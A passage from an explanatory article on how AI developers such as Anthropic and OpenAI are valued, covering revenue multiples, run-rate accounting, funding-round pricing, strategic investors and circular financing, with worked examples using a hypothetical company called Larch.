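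Real companies of similar size also have very different multiples. In June 2026 Rolfes put the data-software company Databricks at 24.8 times its estimated revenue run-rate of $5.4 billion, and xAI at 78.1 times its $3.2 billion. xAI's $250 billion valuation came from the terms of its merger with SpaceX. With a cash margin of 32.5%, xAI's revenue would have to grow by about 140% a year for four years, or 52% a year for ten, to justify that valuation. Current profits did not support the price, as xAI spent $2.4 billion on research and development in the first quarter, roughly three times its revenue, according to Kwok's May Reuters column, *Anthropic’s turbo-growth is only half the AI story*.

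Kwok thought Anthropic's price was hard to defend compared with that of Palantir, a data-analysis company that traded at about 41 times revenue. Palantir had operating margins near 60%, while Anthropic expected 5% in the second quarter. The comparison is fair on present profits, but Palantir's multiple also depends on growth. If Palantir keeps 48% of revenue after tax, it is worth 5.5 times revenue without fast growth. To justify a multiple of 41, its revenue would have to grow about 37% a year for ten years, or somewhat less after counting the cash it would earn in the meantime.

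### The multiple at each round

Anthropic reported run-rate revenue of more than $5 billion in August 2025. Its valuation after a funding round that September was $183 billion, and Fortune (2026) still gave that figure for December. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a $380 billion valuation and run-rate revenue of $14 billion.

When Anthropic listed in November, its offer price of $83 a share valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The latest public figure for its revenue run rate was more than $65 billion, for the end of July (The Next Web, *Anthropic's revenue run rate tops $65bn*).

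OpenAI's sales in the first quarter of 2026 were $5.7 billion, according to Kwok, or about $2 billion a month and $24 billion a year. By September it was on track to exceed $40 billion in annualised revenue, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026).

The "growth needed" column below gives the yearly growth, sustained for four years, that would justify each multiple, assuming a 12% discount rate, a 32.5% cash margin and 3% growth afterwards.

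| Company and date | Valuation | Yearly revenue | Multiple | Growth needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $183 billion | $5 billion | 36.6 | 98% | Fortune |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27.1 | 84% | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 | 72% | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, listing, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $65 billion | 23.1 | 77% | Oreskovic, The Next Web |
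| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | $24 billion | 35.5 | 97% | Rolfes, Kwok |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $1.265 trillion | $40 billion | 31.6 | 91% | Axios |

Between February and May, Anthropic's revenue grew 3.4 times and its valuation grew 2.5 times, so the ratio of valuation to revenue fell from 27.1 to 20.5. Revenue growth drove the increase in valuation, and the lower multiple made that increase smaller. If the multiple had stayed at 27.1, the May valuation would have been about $1.28 trillion.

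Growth that buyers already expect does not raise the price when it arrives. A February buyer who had foreseen a $47 billion run-rate in May would have needed the company to be worth only about 3% more by then, as the return for waiting three months. The multiple would have fallen to about 10, even after adding the $65 billion of new cash. Spring sales had surprised buyers, and they paid twice that multiple in May, so they had probably raised their forecasts for later years.

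OpenAI has had the higher multiple even though Anthropic has grown faster. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from $14 billion to $65 billion between February and July, while OpenAI's rose from about $24 billion to about $40 billion between March and September. If both prices are right, OpenAI's investors must expect faster later growth or higher margins than Anthropic's, or accept a lower return. Rolfes, who scored Anthropic far above OpenAI on business quality, concluded in June that one of the two was mispriced. The companies also count revenue differently, which explains a small part of the gap.

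*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (Inquisitr, 2026), citing Axios, put the company's value at the listing at $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which is also the usual basis for funding rounds. Eight days earlier, *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (The Straits Times, 2026) carried a Reuters calculation that counted only outstanding shares and reached at most $1.02 trillion, at $78 a share. After the first day of trading, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) put the company at about $1.75 trillion, or 27 times the $65 billion run-rate. Bhuiyan's $1.3 trillion is 20 times the run-rate.

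Some analysts subtract a company's cash from its valuation before dividing by revenue, because a buyer of the whole company would also get the cash. Anthropic had about $122 billion of cash and short-term investments after the May round. Subtracting that leaves $843 billion, or 17.9 times run-rate revenue.

### Which revenue to divide by

Anthropic's multiple at the $1.5 trillion offer price could be anywhere from 22 to 326, depending on the measure of revenue.

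| Measure | Revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar year 2025 | $4.6 billion | 326 |
| Twelve months to September 2026 | about $35 billion | 42 |
| First nine months of 2026, scaled to a year | $44 billion | 34 |
| Run-rate at the end of July 2026 | $65 billion | 23 |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $68 billion | 22 |

The twelve-month figure is an estimate. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about 13 times the amount a year earlier. That implies about $2.5 billion for the same months of 2025, which leaves about $2.1 billion of that year's revenue for the last quarter.

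The gap between past revenue and the run-rate is smaller at OpenAI. Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026) put the company's 2025 revenue at $13 billion, so the March price was 66 times the previous year's revenue and 35.5 times the run-rate. In June, Rolfes expected Anthropic to report revenue of $35 billion to $44 billion for 2026, which would make the May price 22 to 28 times that year's revenue. By September, Anthropic's revenue for the year had almost reached the bottom of that range. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion, and May's buyers will have paid 19 times that.

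Companies choose how to calculate a run-rate. According to a report by Kwok that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, then adds one month's subscriptions multiplied by 12. The method is reasonable, since 13 periods of 28 days cover 364 days, but usage can stop at any time. Uber had spent its whole 2026 AI budget by April, as Kwok noted in the May column. A run-rate would count a month of that spending as if Uber could repeat it twelve times. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, Rolfes therefore wanted to know how much usage customers had contractually committed to and how much revenue came from the largest customers.

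Anthropic's accounts have so far supported its run-rate figures. Second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion comes to $46.4 billion a year, close to the $47 billion run rate the company gave in May. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up 47% from the second quarter, after growing 144% the quarter before.

Comparing the July run-rate with the third-quarter total suggests a sharper slowdown than those percentages do. A run-rate of $65 billion means about $5.4 billion of sales in July, which leaves $11.5 billion for August and September together, or about $5.8 billion a month. Sales would reach those figures by growing roughly 4% a month from July, which compounds to about 65% a year. Much of the 47% rise therefore probably happened between May and July. The estimate is rough because investors heard only that the run-rate had passed $65 billion, and a higher July figure would mean slower growth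 afterwards.

Growth of 65% a year is within the 62% to 73% required by the May price, but below the 77% required by the offer price on the table's assumptions. Buyers at the listing could still justify the offer price if they expected fast growth to last longer than four years. Nolan reported that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock pay and the charitable charges, also fell from 19% to 15% between the two quarters.

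Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently, mainly for sales through cloud partners. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and treats the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, including some through Microsoft. The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios that the choice depends on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Two companies with the same business can therefore report different revenue.

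A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net counting would reduce its revenue by 6% to 10%. On the May figures, that would raise the multiple from 20.5 to between 21.8 and 22.8, closing at most about a sixth of the gap with OpenAI's 35.5. Rolfes also considered leaving out sales to Amazon and Google, which are both customers of and investors in Anthropic. With both adjustments, and with an estimate of reported revenue instead of the run-rate, revenue came to $25 billion to $35 billion, or a multiple of 28 to 39.

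Counting revenue net instead of gross does not change what a company is worth, because its owners get the same cash. Suppose a customer pays $100. The cloud provider keeps $20, computing costs $50, and the remaining $30 is free cash flow. The cash margin is 30% of gross revenue or 37.5% of net revenue. If the business is worth $2,000, the multiple is 20 on gross revenue and 25 on net revenue, and the higher margin explains the higher multiple. Mixing the two leads to mistakes, for example when a multiple from a company that reports net revenue is applied to one that reports gross revenue.

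Gross margin also depends on how the partners' share is counted. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Anthropic counts it as a sales and marketing cost, so it does not reduce gross profit. In the example, gross margin would be 50% under Anthropic's method and 37.5% under net counting.

### Companies with no revenue

A company without sales has no finite revenue multiple. Rolfes listed Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion with $0 in revenue and an infinite multiple. The present-value method still works because it requires only an estimate of future cash.

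Suppose Safe Superintelligence has a 2% chance of being worth $2 trillion, about Anthropic's peak value on its first day of trading, and is otherwise worth nothing. Its expected value would be $40 billion, more than its $32 billion valuation. But if success took ten years, a buyer who required a 12% annual return would pay only $12.9 billion today. To justify a price of $32 billion, the chance of success would have to be 5% if it took ten years, or about 2.8% if it took five.

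The company would also need more money before it succeeded. If it sold later investors new shares amounting to half the company, and spent the proceeds on research, today's buyers would own half as much of the eventual $2 trillion. They would then need a 10% chance of success within ten years.

Some investors value only the successful outcome and use a very high discount rate to allow for failure. Discounting $2 trillion at about 51% a year for ten years also gives $32 billion. The two methods agree because a 5% chance of surviving ten years is the same as a 26% risk of failure every year, and the 51% rate combines that risk with the 12% return. Applying the 51% rate to a forecast that already averages in the failures would count the risk of failure twice.

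Averaging also matters for companies with large revenues. The PitchBook cases described earlier have midpoint values for Anthropic of $235 billion in the bear case, $712.5 billion in the base case and $1.4 trillion in the bull case. The $965 billion price is above the base case, but it can still be reasonable if the bull case is likely enough. A buyer who gave the bear case a 20% chance, the base case 29% and the bull case 51% would value the company at about $965 billion. A buyer who thought all three equally likely would value it at $782.5 billion. Even a buyer who ruled out the bear case would need to give the bull case about a 37% chance to reach $965 billion. Buyers at the May price therefore either thought the bull case at least that likely or rejected PitchBook's cases.

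### Whether uncertainty raises a price

Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argued in *Stock Valuation and Learning about Profitability* (2003) that uncertainty about a young company's long-run profitability can raise its value, because growth compounds.

Suppose Larch's revenue of $100 million will certainly grow by 40% a year for ten years, reaching $2.9 billion. Now suppose growth will be either 20% or 60% a year, with equal chances. The average growth rate is still 40%, but revenue ends at either $620 million or $11 billion, an average of $5.8 billion. With the same margin and discount rate, the company is worth twice as much in the second case.

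In Pástor and Veronesi's model, a company that pays no dividends reinvests its profits, so its assets compound at its rate of profit. Uncertainty about that rate raises its market-to-book ratio (market value divided by the accounting value of net assets). The model predicts that the ratio will fall as a company ages and investors learn how profitable it is, with the fastest fall in the early years. Their data on US shares matched both predictions. Anthropic's multiple also fell from 36.6 to 20.5 as investors learned more about it, but the growth it had already achieved would explain that even if uncertainty had no effect.

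In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006), Pástor and Veronesi applied the idea to technology shares. They calculated how much uncertainty about future profits would justify Nasdaq prices at their peak in March 2000, and judged the amount high but plausible. The same uncertainty could explain why those shares moved so sharply from day to day. The index later lost more than three-quarters of its value, but that does not refute the argument, because investors who are uncertain can make a reasonable bet and lose.

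Nobody can measure investors' uncertainty directly, so an analyst can always assume enough of it to justify a price. Volatility is a partial check on that assumption. On Anthropic's first day of trading, its shares reached $114.99 and were back at about $95 by the afternoon. A comment quoted by CBS News attributed such swings partly to "wildly different opinions" about the company's future profits. However, the model concerns the uncertainty each investor feels, which is different from disagreement between investors.

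Uncertainty about growth raises a company's value less when investors require a higher return. For example, one company will certainly grow by 3% a year forever, while another is equally likely to grow by 0% or 6% a year forever. At a discount rate of 9%, the uncertain company's free cash flow is worth 35% more. The difference is 14% at a discount rate of 12% and 7% at 15%. Pástor and Veronesi likewise found that uncertainty had its largest effect when investors demanded little extra return for holding shares.

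More uncertainty can also lower a price. If Larch's market limits its revenue to $3 billion, certain growth of 40% a year still takes it to $2.9 billion. With uncertain growth, its revenue now ends at either $620 million or $3 billion. The average is $1.8 billion, so the uncertain version is worth 37% less than the certain one. Anthropic is much closer to such a limit than a small company. From $68 billion a year, growth of 70% would take its revenue past $1.5 trillion, Damodaran's best case for 2036, within six years. Uncertainty about its growth rate should therefore add much less to its price than it might to Larch's.

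Investors may also be unable to spread the risk. An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies can largely ignore the chance that one laboratory's research fails. But a collapse in demand for AI would hurt chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers together, and investors would want a higher return for bearing that risk. If uncertainty about Larch's growth were of that kind and raised the discount rate from 12% to 16%, the company would be worth slightly less than if its growth were certain, even with no limit on its market.

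Finally, the result depends on keeping the average growth rate the same. If an investor's estimate of $2.9 billion for Larch's revenue in ten years is already an average over good and bad outcomes, a wider range around it adds nothing to the value. An analyst who adds a premium for uncertainty to that estimate counts the good outcomes twice.

### The option to stop paying

Investors can gain from uncertainty even when the average outcome stays the same, because they can stop funding a company that is failing. Suppose a laboratory needs $1 billion now and another $4 billion in two years. It has a 10% chance of success, which would make it worth $30 billion, and is otherwise worthless. An investor who had to commit all $5 billion at the start would get back $3 billion on average, a loss of $2 billion.

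If the investor can wait for the results before paying the $4 billion, the expected profit is 10% of $26 billion minus the first $1 billion, or $1.6 billion, ignoring discounting. The $3.6 billion difference comes from not spending the $4 billion in the 90% of cases where the research fails.

Unlike in the Larch example, a wider range of outcomes raises the investor's expected profit here even if the average value stays the same. If the laboratory has a 5% chance of being worth $60 billion and is otherwise worth nothing, its average value is still $3 billion, but the expected profit rises to $1.8 billion. The investor makes the second payment less often but gains more when the investment succeeds.

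Eduardo Schwartz and Mark Moon applied this kind of reasoning in *Rational Pricing of Internet Companies* (2000). They simulated many possible paths for a company's revenue, growth and costs. If the company ran out of cash, it went bankrupt, and shareholders lost their stake but owed nothing more. Schwartz and Moon found that a company with a real chance of bankruptcy could still justify a very high price if its revenue was growing fast enough and that growth was volatile enough. The value was also highly sensitive to the starting assumptions, so the model could support a wide range of prices.

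The option is worth most when investors get bad news before the money is spent. Investors in a company with customers get new evidence every month. Safe Superintelligence has no product, so its investors must judge research results that few outsiders can assess, and they may know little more at the next payment than they did at the first. Long contracts also reduce the option's value. By Tully's count, Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion of its computing commitments, so it could not save that money if demand fell. Shareholders could still refuse to put in more, and the suppliers would bear some of the loss.

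### When nobody can estimate the odds

These methods all require a probability of success, and there is little evidence for estimating one for a company like Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI have both passed valuations of $1 trillion, but they are the most successful of a small group of AI developers, so a success rate based on them would leave out the failures. Both were also selling products long before they reached that value.

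Small changes in the probability of success have large effects on the price. With a $2 trillion payoff after ten years and a 12% discount rate, a 1% chance of success is worth $6.4 billion and a 10% chance is worth $64 billion, before any dilution. An investor who can't tell a 1% chance from a 10% one can't tell whether a price of $32 billion is five times what the company is worth or half of it. That investor can only calculate the probability that would justify the price, about 5%, and decide whether to bet on it.

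The economist Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that many people prefer a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds, even when they have no reason to think the unknown odds are worse. If most investors share that preference, a company with unknowable prospects should sell for less than its expected value.

But a private company needs only a few buyers. An investor who thinks the chance is 10% will gladly invest at a $32 billion valuation. One who thinks it is 1% will stay away, and rarely has a practical way to bet against the company. The valuation can therefore reflect the hopes of the most optimistic investors, even if most who considered the company thought the price far too high.

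## How a private funding round arrives at a price

In a funding round, a private company usually negotiates the price with one or two investors, and the other investors pay the same price.

### The steps of a round

Larch expects to lose $110 million of cash in 2026, so its founders decide to raise about $100 million. They show the company's accounts and forecasts, in confidence, to a handful of investors. An interested investor checks the figures, calls Larch's customers and has engineers test the product. It then sends a term sheet, a short document that proposes a price per share and the rights that come with the shares. When Larch accepts one, the investor that sent it becomes the lead investor, and other investors decide whether to buy the remaining shares on the same terms. Lawyers draw up the contracts, the investors sign them and send the money, and the round closes.

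*How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2016) surveyed venture capitalists, who invest professionally in young private companies, about how they choose and make investments. For each investment it made, a firm considered about 100 companies and met the managers of roughly 25. The average deal took 83 days, including 118 hours of checks. Firms sent out 1.7 term sheets for every deal they closed, which implies that many companies had a choice of offers.

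Investors sometimes approach a company first. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors offered to fund OpenAI at a valuation of $1.2 trillion. OpenAI wanted at least $1.5 trillion, pointing to its latest models and to demand for its coding tool, Codex. The reported price in November was $1.25 trillion, much closer to the investors' figure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, so the company could not threaten to sell shares to the public instead.

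The $300 billion gap between the two valuations made little difference to existing shareholders' stakes. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026), the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was seeking $20 billion. That sum would buy 1.64% of the company at a pre-money valuation of $1.2 trillion and 1.32% at $1.5 trillion. The difference is about 0.3% of OpenAI, worth roughly $4 billion. A company that sells only a small stake can therefore push for a high headline price, or accept a lower one, at little direct cost to its existing shareholders.

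Large rounds often have several lead investors. In Anthropic's February 2026 round, the Singaporean state fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue led, five others co-led, and a larger group of investors joined them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). Investors who follow rely partly on the leads' vetting. This saves effort, but a round with twenty investors may reflect only two or three independent judgements of the price.

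### How investors choose the price

The venture method works backwards from the exit, the day when the investor can sell, usually through an IPO or a sale of the whole company. The formula is:

post-money valuation = value at exit × percentage kept ÷ required multiple

The value at exit is what the company will be worth if its plan works. The required multiple is how many times their money the investors want back. The percentage kept allows for dilution, which shrinks each holder's stake as the company issues more shares.

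Suppose a lead investor thinks Larch could be worth $6 billion in five years and wants five times its money. Dividing $6 billion by five gives a valuation of $1.2 billion today. Later rounds and staff awards will probably shrink each current holder's stake by a sixth, so the investor lowers the valuation to $1 billion. The $100 million round then buys 10% of Larch, which would shrink to 8.3% by the exit and be worth $500 million. Without the adjustment for dilution, the investor would make only 4.2 times its money.

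Getting back five times an investment in five years is a return of 38% a year, far above the 12% used in the earlier valuations of Larch. Most of the difference allows for the chance of failure, as the 51% rate does in the Safe Superintelligence example. If Larch has a 35% chance of reaching $6 billion and is otherwise worth nothing, a buyer at the $1 billion valuation earns 12% a year on average. Two investors may both ask for five times their money but assume quite different chances of success.

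In a survey by Gompers and colleagues, venture capitalists who used a target multiple wanted 5.5 times their money on average. For investors who bought into OpenAI at $852 billion, that would require a value of $4.7 trillion, which no investor can have expected soon. Late-stage investors in the survey, who back more established companies, wanted 28% to 29% a year. An investor who bought in March, wanted 28% a year and expected a listing after eighteen months would have needed OpenAI to reach about $1.23 trillion, ignoring dilution.

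Investors also price a company by comparing it with similar ones. If companies like Larch have recently sold shares at about six times run-rate revenue, Larch's $150 million run-rate suggests a pre-money valuation of about $900 million. In October 2024 investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, which Fortune (2024) calculated was 13 times the revenue the company projected for 2025. OpenAI beat that projection, with revenue of $13.1 billion according to Quartz's *OpenAI just closed the biggest funding round in Silicon Valley history* (2026), so the valuation was about 12 times its actual 2025 revenue.

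Valuing a company by comparison is quick, but the result depends on which other company an investor picks. In May 2026, OpenAI's March multiple of 35.5 times revenue would have put Anthropic at $1.67 trillion and the Databricks multiple of 24.8 would have put it at $1.17 trillion, but investors valued it at $965 billion. Revenue figures can also be uncertain. Deutscher relayed a report that OpenAI had ended September with $50 billion of net annualised revenue, while Axios had given $40 billion. On the higher figure, OpenAI's November price was 25 times revenue instead of about 32.

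Valuing companies by comparison also spreads mistakes. If investors overpay for one AI developer, that price helps justify the next developer's price, and a whole group of companies can be overpriced while each looks reasonable beside the others.

Some investors simply decide how much to invest and what percentage they want, and the valuation follows. A fund that invests $100 million for 10% of Larch has valued it at $1 billion without forecasting anything. About half the firms in the survey set valuations this way, and early-stage firms did so more often than late-stage ones.

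### Prices from buyers who do not calculate profits

Gompers, Gornall and colleagues surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms between November 2015 and March 2016, and published the results in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2020. The firms managed 63% of US venture money.

| Practice | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Use the multiple of cash invested | 63% |
| Use the yearly rate of return | 42% |
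| Use present value | 22% |
| Use no financial measure | 9% |
| Do not forecast cash flows: all firms | 20% |
| Do not forecast cash flows: early-stage firms | 31% |
| Do not forecast cash flows: late-stage firms | 7% |

Only about a fifth of these investors used the method that finance textbooks recommend, and almost half said they often made gut decisions. Those who made forecasts typically looked three or four years ahead, and a forecast of that length for Larch would end before its first year of positive cash flow.

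These investors' prices can still depend on expected profits. When setting a valuation, 86% of firms considered the exit important, a larger share than for any other factor. An investor estimating Larch's IPO price is predicting what buyers will pay, and those buyers may calculate future profits themselves. A multiple also implies a forecast, as the earlier formula showed. Skipping the calculation does not seem to have led to poor returns. Earlier research cited by Gompers and colleagues found that venture funds had, on average, beaten the stock market after fees.

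A funding-round price reflects expected profits only if someone along the way estimates them. If buyers at the IPO look mainly at the price in the previous funding round, and investors in that round look mainly at the IPO, nobody has done so. In the survey, 91% of venture capitalists thought private companies valued at more than $1 billion were overvalued, and those who had invested in such companies agreed as often as those who had not. Some of these investors may have thought their own holdings were exceptions. Others may have expected to sell at a still higher price, or decided the shares were too expensive only after buying them.

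Investors also reported that fewer than 30% of the companies they backed met their projections. Only 5% of investment firms required a higher return for market-wide risks, which investors cannot avoid by owning many companies. A slump in demand for AI would be such a risk, so a venture capitalist who used the usual target return for every company would probably pay too much for an AI developer.

The survey is a weak guide to the largest rounds because the median firm's rounds averaged $11 million, and OpenAI's March round was about 11,000 times that size. Buyers in OpenAI's round included BlackRock, T. Rowe Price and Temasek, which also manage large holdings of listed shares and have analysts to forecast cash flows. The difference between early-stage and late-stage firms suggests that buyers do more forecasting as companies mature. It is unknown how much forecasts influenced the $852 billion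 price.

### Why companies raise money in stages

Larch's forecast losses total $285 million. If it raised all of that now at a pre-money valuation of $900 million, the investors would get 24% of the company. Instead it raises $100 million for 10% and plans to raise the other $185 million in about a year, when everyone will know how well its next model has sold. Suppose Larch is then equally likely to be worth $1.84 billion or $400 million before the new money.

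| Larch's plan | Investors' combined stake |
|---|---|
| Raise $285 million now | 24% |
| Raise it in two stages, and the model sells well | 18% |
| Raise it in two stages, and the model sells badly | 38% |

If both prices are fair, the existing shareholders' stake is worth about $1 billion on average under either plan. Raising the money in stages helps because people can act on what they learn along the way. The first $100 million buys investors a year of sales figures as well as 10% of Larch, and they can refuse to pay the $185 million if the model fails badly enough, like the investor in the earlier laboratory example.

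Offering the money in stages also gives investors a clue about what the founders believe. Founders who are sure that the model will sell expect to give up 18%, so they should be willing to wait. Founders who doubt it would rather take the whole $285 million today. But some confident founders also want all the money at once, because a company that runs short during a market slump may be unable to sell shares at a reasonable price.

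OpenAI's recent history shows how much stages can save a company whose value rises. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) lists three rounds:

| Round | Raised | Post-money valuation | Stake sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | 4.2% |
| March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | 13.3% |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% |

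Together the three rounds raised $168.6 billion and reduced earlier holders' percentages by 29%, not counting the effect of any other shares OpenAI issued. Raising the same sum at the October 2024 price would have given the new investors 53% of the company, and OpenAI would probably have found few willing investors. Its sales grew from about $300 million a month in August 2024 to $2 billion a month by March 2026, so investors in the later rounds were paying for a company that had already shown it could grow.

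A company can also split a single round into instalments, often called tranches. The price is the same for every instalment, so later payments don't reflect new information about the company's value, but they can still depend on events. Fortune (2025) reported that in the March 2025 round, OpenAI was to receive $10 billion at first and $30 billion by the end of the year. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor that led the round, could reduce its contribution if OpenAI failed to restructure in time.

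### OpenAI's March 2026 round

OpenAI's next large round also consisted partly of promises to invest. OpenAI (2026) announced on 31 March that it had closed the round "with $122 billion in committed capital". Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had promised $110 billion of it in February. The payment terms below come from Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* and Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

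| Investor | Amount | When OpenAI would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $15 billion | 31 March |
| Amazon | $35 billion | On certain milestones or a US listing, by the end of 2028 |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | $10 billion at the start, on 1 July and on 1 October |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | $10 billion at the start, on 1 July and on 1 October |
| Others | $12 billion | Around the closing |

On these terms, only about $47 billion, or 39% of the total, was due around the closing, but the $852 billion post-money valuation includes the full $122 billion. If Amazon's conditional money had never arrived, the valuation at the same share price would have been $817 billion.

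The smaller buyers had little influence over the price. Banks sold just over $3 billion of the shares to individual clients, the first time OpenAI had raised money this way. Those clients could either buy at the price larger investors had already accepted or not buy at all.

Amazon's terms were more favourable than "committed capital" suggests. It had to buy the remaining $35 billion of shares if OpenAI reached the undisclosed milestones or listed in the United States, but it could also buy them at any time at the price fixed in February. If OpenAI's value fell and neither event occurred, Amazon could let the agreement lapse at the end of 2028. At November's price, the shares it could buy for $35 billion would be worth about $51 billion. This right was valuable from the day Amazon received it, so Amazon was in effect paying somewhat less than the headline price.

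Amazon finished investing in OpenAI before the company listed its shares. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, it invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion by the end of July, and did not explain why. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI files for IPO after Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI had filed for an IPO confidentially on 8 June. But GeekWire, which studied the contract, found that the listing deadline would come no earlier than five business days after a public filing, which OpenAI had not made. Reaching the secret milestone would have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares within five business days. Amazon bought only part of them in the second quarter, which suggests that it chose to buy, at least at first. If Nvidia and SoftBank also paid on schedule, OpenAI had the full $122 billion by October.

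### Investors who are also suppliers

Amazon and Nvidia are strategic investors, meaning they also do business with the company whose shares they buy. On the day Amazon agreed to invest, OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion over eight years with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on top of an existing $38 billion contract. It also promised to use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, about the output of two large nuclear plants. GeekWire reported that the deals were linked, and that Amazon would no longer have to invest the $35 billion if the companies ended their collaboration agreement.

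Such an investor can rationally pay more for shares than a purely financial one. Suppose Larch is worth $1 billion, including $100 million of new money. A fund investing the $100 million would want 10% of the company. A cloud company offers $100 million if Larch agrees to spend $50 million a year on its servers for four years. The cloud company keeps 30% of those sales as profit, or $15 million a year, which is worth about $46 million today at a 12% discount rate. It breaks even if its shares are worth $54 million, so it can accept 5.4% of Larch instead of 10%. That would give Larch a post-money valuation of $1.84 billion, although its prospects are no better.

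The same arithmetic gives a rough upper limit for Amazon. If OpenAI spends the $100 billion evenly over eight years and Amazon keeps 35% of it as profit, that profit is worth about $22 billion today. Amazon's $50 billion bought 5.9% of OpenAI at the March valuation, so Amazon would break even if OpenAI were worth about $480 billion, a little over half that valuation.

A cloud company has reason to pay more for an AI company's shares only if the investment brings it profit it would not otherwise earn. Amazon's profit from renting servers to OpenAI does not count if OpenAI would have rented them anyway, or if Amazon could have rented them to someone else at the same price. Computing was scarce enough in 2026 that Anthropic paid high short-term prices, so a cloud company could probably have found other customers. The benefit is larger for a new product such as Amazon's Trainium chip, because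 winning a famous customer may persuade others to try it.

Anthropic's May round depended less on suppliers than OpenAI's March round did. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied 90% of the money in OpenAI's round. Amazon and Nvidia sell OpenAI computing, and SoftBank is a partner in its data centres. Financial investors led Anthropic's round, according to the business publication Verdict, and the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also took part. Cloud companies supplied 23% of the money. Anthropic's price of $965 billion is therefore better evidence of what purely financial buyers would pay than OpenAI's price of $852 billion.

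### The charge of circular financing

Critics argue that some of this money goes round in a circle. A supplier invests in an AI developer, the developer spends the money on the supplier's products, and the supplier reports the spending as sales. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition regulator, published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment. According to Tom's Hardware's *The FTC is concerned about Big Tech-AI startup partnerships*, staff used "circular spending" to mean requiring developers to spend part of the investment on the investor's own services. Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was in credits for Microsoft's cloud.

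The report dealt mainly with competition, but the practice can also distort prices. If the cloud company invests $100 million in Larch and Larch spends $50 million of it on the cloud company's servers in the first year, the cloud company's revenue rises by $50 million. Shareholders who valued the cloud company at ten times its revenue would then value it $500 million higher, although it supplied the cash for those sales. Larch's valuation would partly reflect the cloud company's wish to sell servers, and investors comparing Larch with its rivals could apply Larch's inflated multiple to them.

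One reply is that most of the money does not come back, because Amazon has to pay for chips, buildings and electricity. On $50 billion of sales at a 35% margin, it would get back $17.5 billion, and it would lose the other $32.5 billion if its OpenAI shares became worthless. A sensible company would not spend that much just to make its sales look larger, unless its share price mattered far more to it than cash.

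A second reply is that OpenAI has promised to spend twice as much on AWS as Amazon invested in it, so at least half of that spending must come from customers or other investors. OpenAI's customers use the computing it buys, and their payments are independent evidence of demand. Suppliers in other industries also finance their customers' purchases, as car makers do when they lend to drivers.

Those replies address the suggestion that the sales are fake, but they do less to address the worry about risk. If an AI developer fails, a financial investor loses its stake, but a supplier that invested also loses a large customer, perhaps after building data centres for it. Deutscher noted that OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data centre commitments by July. Spread over eight years, they would cost about $83 billion a year, well above its annualised revenue of $50 billion. Unless sales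 keep growing fast, OpenAI will need more money from investors to pay its suppliers, and some of it may again come from those suppliers.

The November round is a partial check on the March price, because one of its lead investors, Coatue, is an investment firm with no chips or cloud services to sell. Investors in the November round paid about 47% more per share than Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had agreed to in February. OpenAI's sales had grown in the meantime, so the higher price does not prove that the earlier one was right, but it makes it unlikely that only suppliers would have paid the earlier price.

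## Why the headline figure can differ from what the shares are worth

Larch's $1 billion headline valuation is the $10 price of a new preferred share multiplied by all 100 million shares. Only 10 million of those are new preferred shares. Suppose the other 90 million, including those that staff can get through options, are common shares with no special rights. If a common share is worth less than $10, Larch is worth less than $1 billion, even if the investors paid a fair price for their preferred shares.

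That leaves three different figures: the headline post-money valuation of $1 billion; the fair value of the whole company, which is what all its shares would fetch in an orderly sale, with each kind at its own price; and the value of one common share, which matters most to founders and staff. Before granting options, a private US company normally pays an outside firm to appraise its common shares, and the result is usually below the price investors paid.

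### What preferred shares pay

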